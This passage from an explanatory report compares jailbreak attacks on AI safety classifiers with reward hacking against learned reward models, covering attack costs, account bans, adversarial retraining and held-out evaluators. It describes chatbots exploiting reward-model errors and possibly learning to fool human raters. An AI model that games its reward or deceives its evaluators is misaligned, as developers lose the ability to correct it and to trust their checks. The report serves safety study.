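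In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. He argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A system that refuses everything would withstand every prompt, so the argument can only apply to systems that do useful work. It also shows only that a successful prompt exists, not whether an attacker would find it or how long that would take.

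### Zero, too costly, or caught in time

A developer could aim to eliminate failures, to make them take more resources to find than most attackers have, or to catch them before anyone is harmed. Much of the disagreement about progress comes from confusing these goals.

The evidence strongly suggests that more rounds of attack and retraining will not reach zero failures. Davies's team broke every model it tried, and the history of image classifiers gives little reason to expect a sudden change. Even if a classifier had no failures left, no finite campaign could demonstrate it.

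Most of the progress is in how much effort an attack takes. The time UK testers needed to break biological safeguards rose to more than seven hours, and FAR.AI's search never broke the two strongest models. NIST's account of Vassilev's work also describes the goal as making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. But the effort has to be high for the attackers the developer worries about, and seven hours is very little for a government, even if it is a lot for someone idly curious. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers need much less effort.

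There is least evidence on whether developers can catch failures in time, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments for releasing their models rely on it. UK AISI ran its automated attack from accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and says that an ordinary account would probably have been banned for repeated flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 660,000 queries in the attack on Anthropic's classifiers had been flagged, and that Anthropic banned each account after 100 flags. The attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts, which would cost far more than $330 and be much easier to notice. Bans could therefore make the attack expensive, but only for whoever searches for the jailbreak.

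Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5 combined making attacks difficult with monitoring for misuse. Outsiders can measure how difficult attacks are by trying them, as FAR.AI did, but only the developer knows how much misuse the monitoring detected and how long that took. NIST also recommends planning to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds, but there is little public evidence about how well any developer does this.

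### Learned evaluators under attack

Developers also train reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model makes mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a reward model that slightly overrates long answers could produce a chatbot that pads all its answers. One obvious remedy, also used for jailbreak classifiers, is to look for inputs that fool the reward model and retrain it on them.

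FAR.AI researchers argue that many plans for making AI safe will fail if the main system, such as a chatbot, can exploit its helpers, such as a reward model. They rate this risk as high when a system trains directly on a learned reward, because the training then rewards it for finding the reward model's mistakes. They rate it as low to medium for a system that only imitates examples and for a tool that only inspects the finished system. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective.

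Reward models seem fragile. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to the inputs of leading reward models that should not have affected how they ranked answers, and their performance fell substantially. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used a method close to automated red teaming. It trained a model to find answers that fooled large reward models, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model more robust and reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training. The result is decent evidence that a round of attack and retraining helps reward models too, but not that further rounds would remove the problem.

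Other alignment researchers argue that no single version of a reward model has to withstand unlimited optimisation. The developer can train the chatbot for a while, ask people to judge its latest answers, correct the reward model and continue. If the chatbot finds an exploit in one round, people see it in the answers they judge, and the next version of the reward model penalises it. On this view, a fragile reward model needs more human feedback, which is expensive but not dangerous.

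This seems right as long as people can recognise a bad answer. The FAR.AI researchers think it could fail if the chatbot finds new exploits faster than people can correct them, or if it learns to fool the people as well. The second problem looks more serious, because chatbots already write code and long scientific arguments that few people can check quickly.

### Where the two settings differ

None of the red-teaming campaigns tested a reward model during training, so the comparison below is an inference from how each process works.

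| | Classifier facing jailbreaks | Reward model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | People who want a forbidden answer, some with automated tools | A training algorithm that reinforces whatever scores well, without any intention to cheat |
| How many queries | 198,000 to 695,000 in each of Anthropic's four rounds | At least one for every answer the chatbot writes in training |
| Feedback | Often only whether the system refused | A numerical score for each answer |
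| Penalty for failed attempts | Flags that may lead to a ban | A low score, which steers the next attempt |
| Whether one error is enough | Usually not for a long project, unless it is universal | Yes, if the chatbot can repeat it |
| Whether anyone can check the right answer | Mostly, because experts can compare it with a list of key points | Easily for code that must pass tests, poorly for answers that people can't judge |
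| Who can stop the search | Nobody, though bans slow it | The developer |

Feedback probably makes the biggest difference. UK AISI's attack was notable partly because it worked with so little information, while most earlier methods needed scores or other detail from the classifier. A training algorithm gets a score on every attempt. It also isn't subject to account bans, which might have made the $330 attack impractical.

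Whether a failure rate is low enough also depends on the number of queries. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries against Anthropic's final system. If a reward model had exploitable errors that were equally rare, and the chatbot's answers were independent attempts, the chatbot would find about five in a training run of a million scored answers, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. Once it found one, training would make it produce similar answers more often. Retraining that reduced errors to this rate would be impressive for a jailbreak classifier but might not be enough for a reward model.

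When training a chatbot against a reward model, the developer has some advantages that it lacks against jailbreakers. It can limit how far it optimises the chatbot, correct the reward model partway through training, or discard the result and restart from an earlier version. It can also let the reward model penalise anything unusual, because too much strictness there only makes training less effective, whereas an overly strict jailbreak classifier annoys customers. A chatbot in training also can't post exploits on a forum for others to copy, as jailbreakers can.

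The goals also carry over, again by inference. A developer doesn't need an error-free reward model if it stops training before the chatbot learns to exploit the errors. Stopping early gives up some of the improvement from training, much as a strict threshold blocks some useful answers. The developer can also try to catch reward hacking before release by checking the chatbot with a separate evaluator not used in training. This works best if the developer runs the check once. The FAR.AI researchers warn that a developer who uses the check to decide which training runs to abandon, or how to adjust the next one, is gradually optimising against it as well. After enough runs, the remaining chatbot may be the one whose faults the check can't detect.
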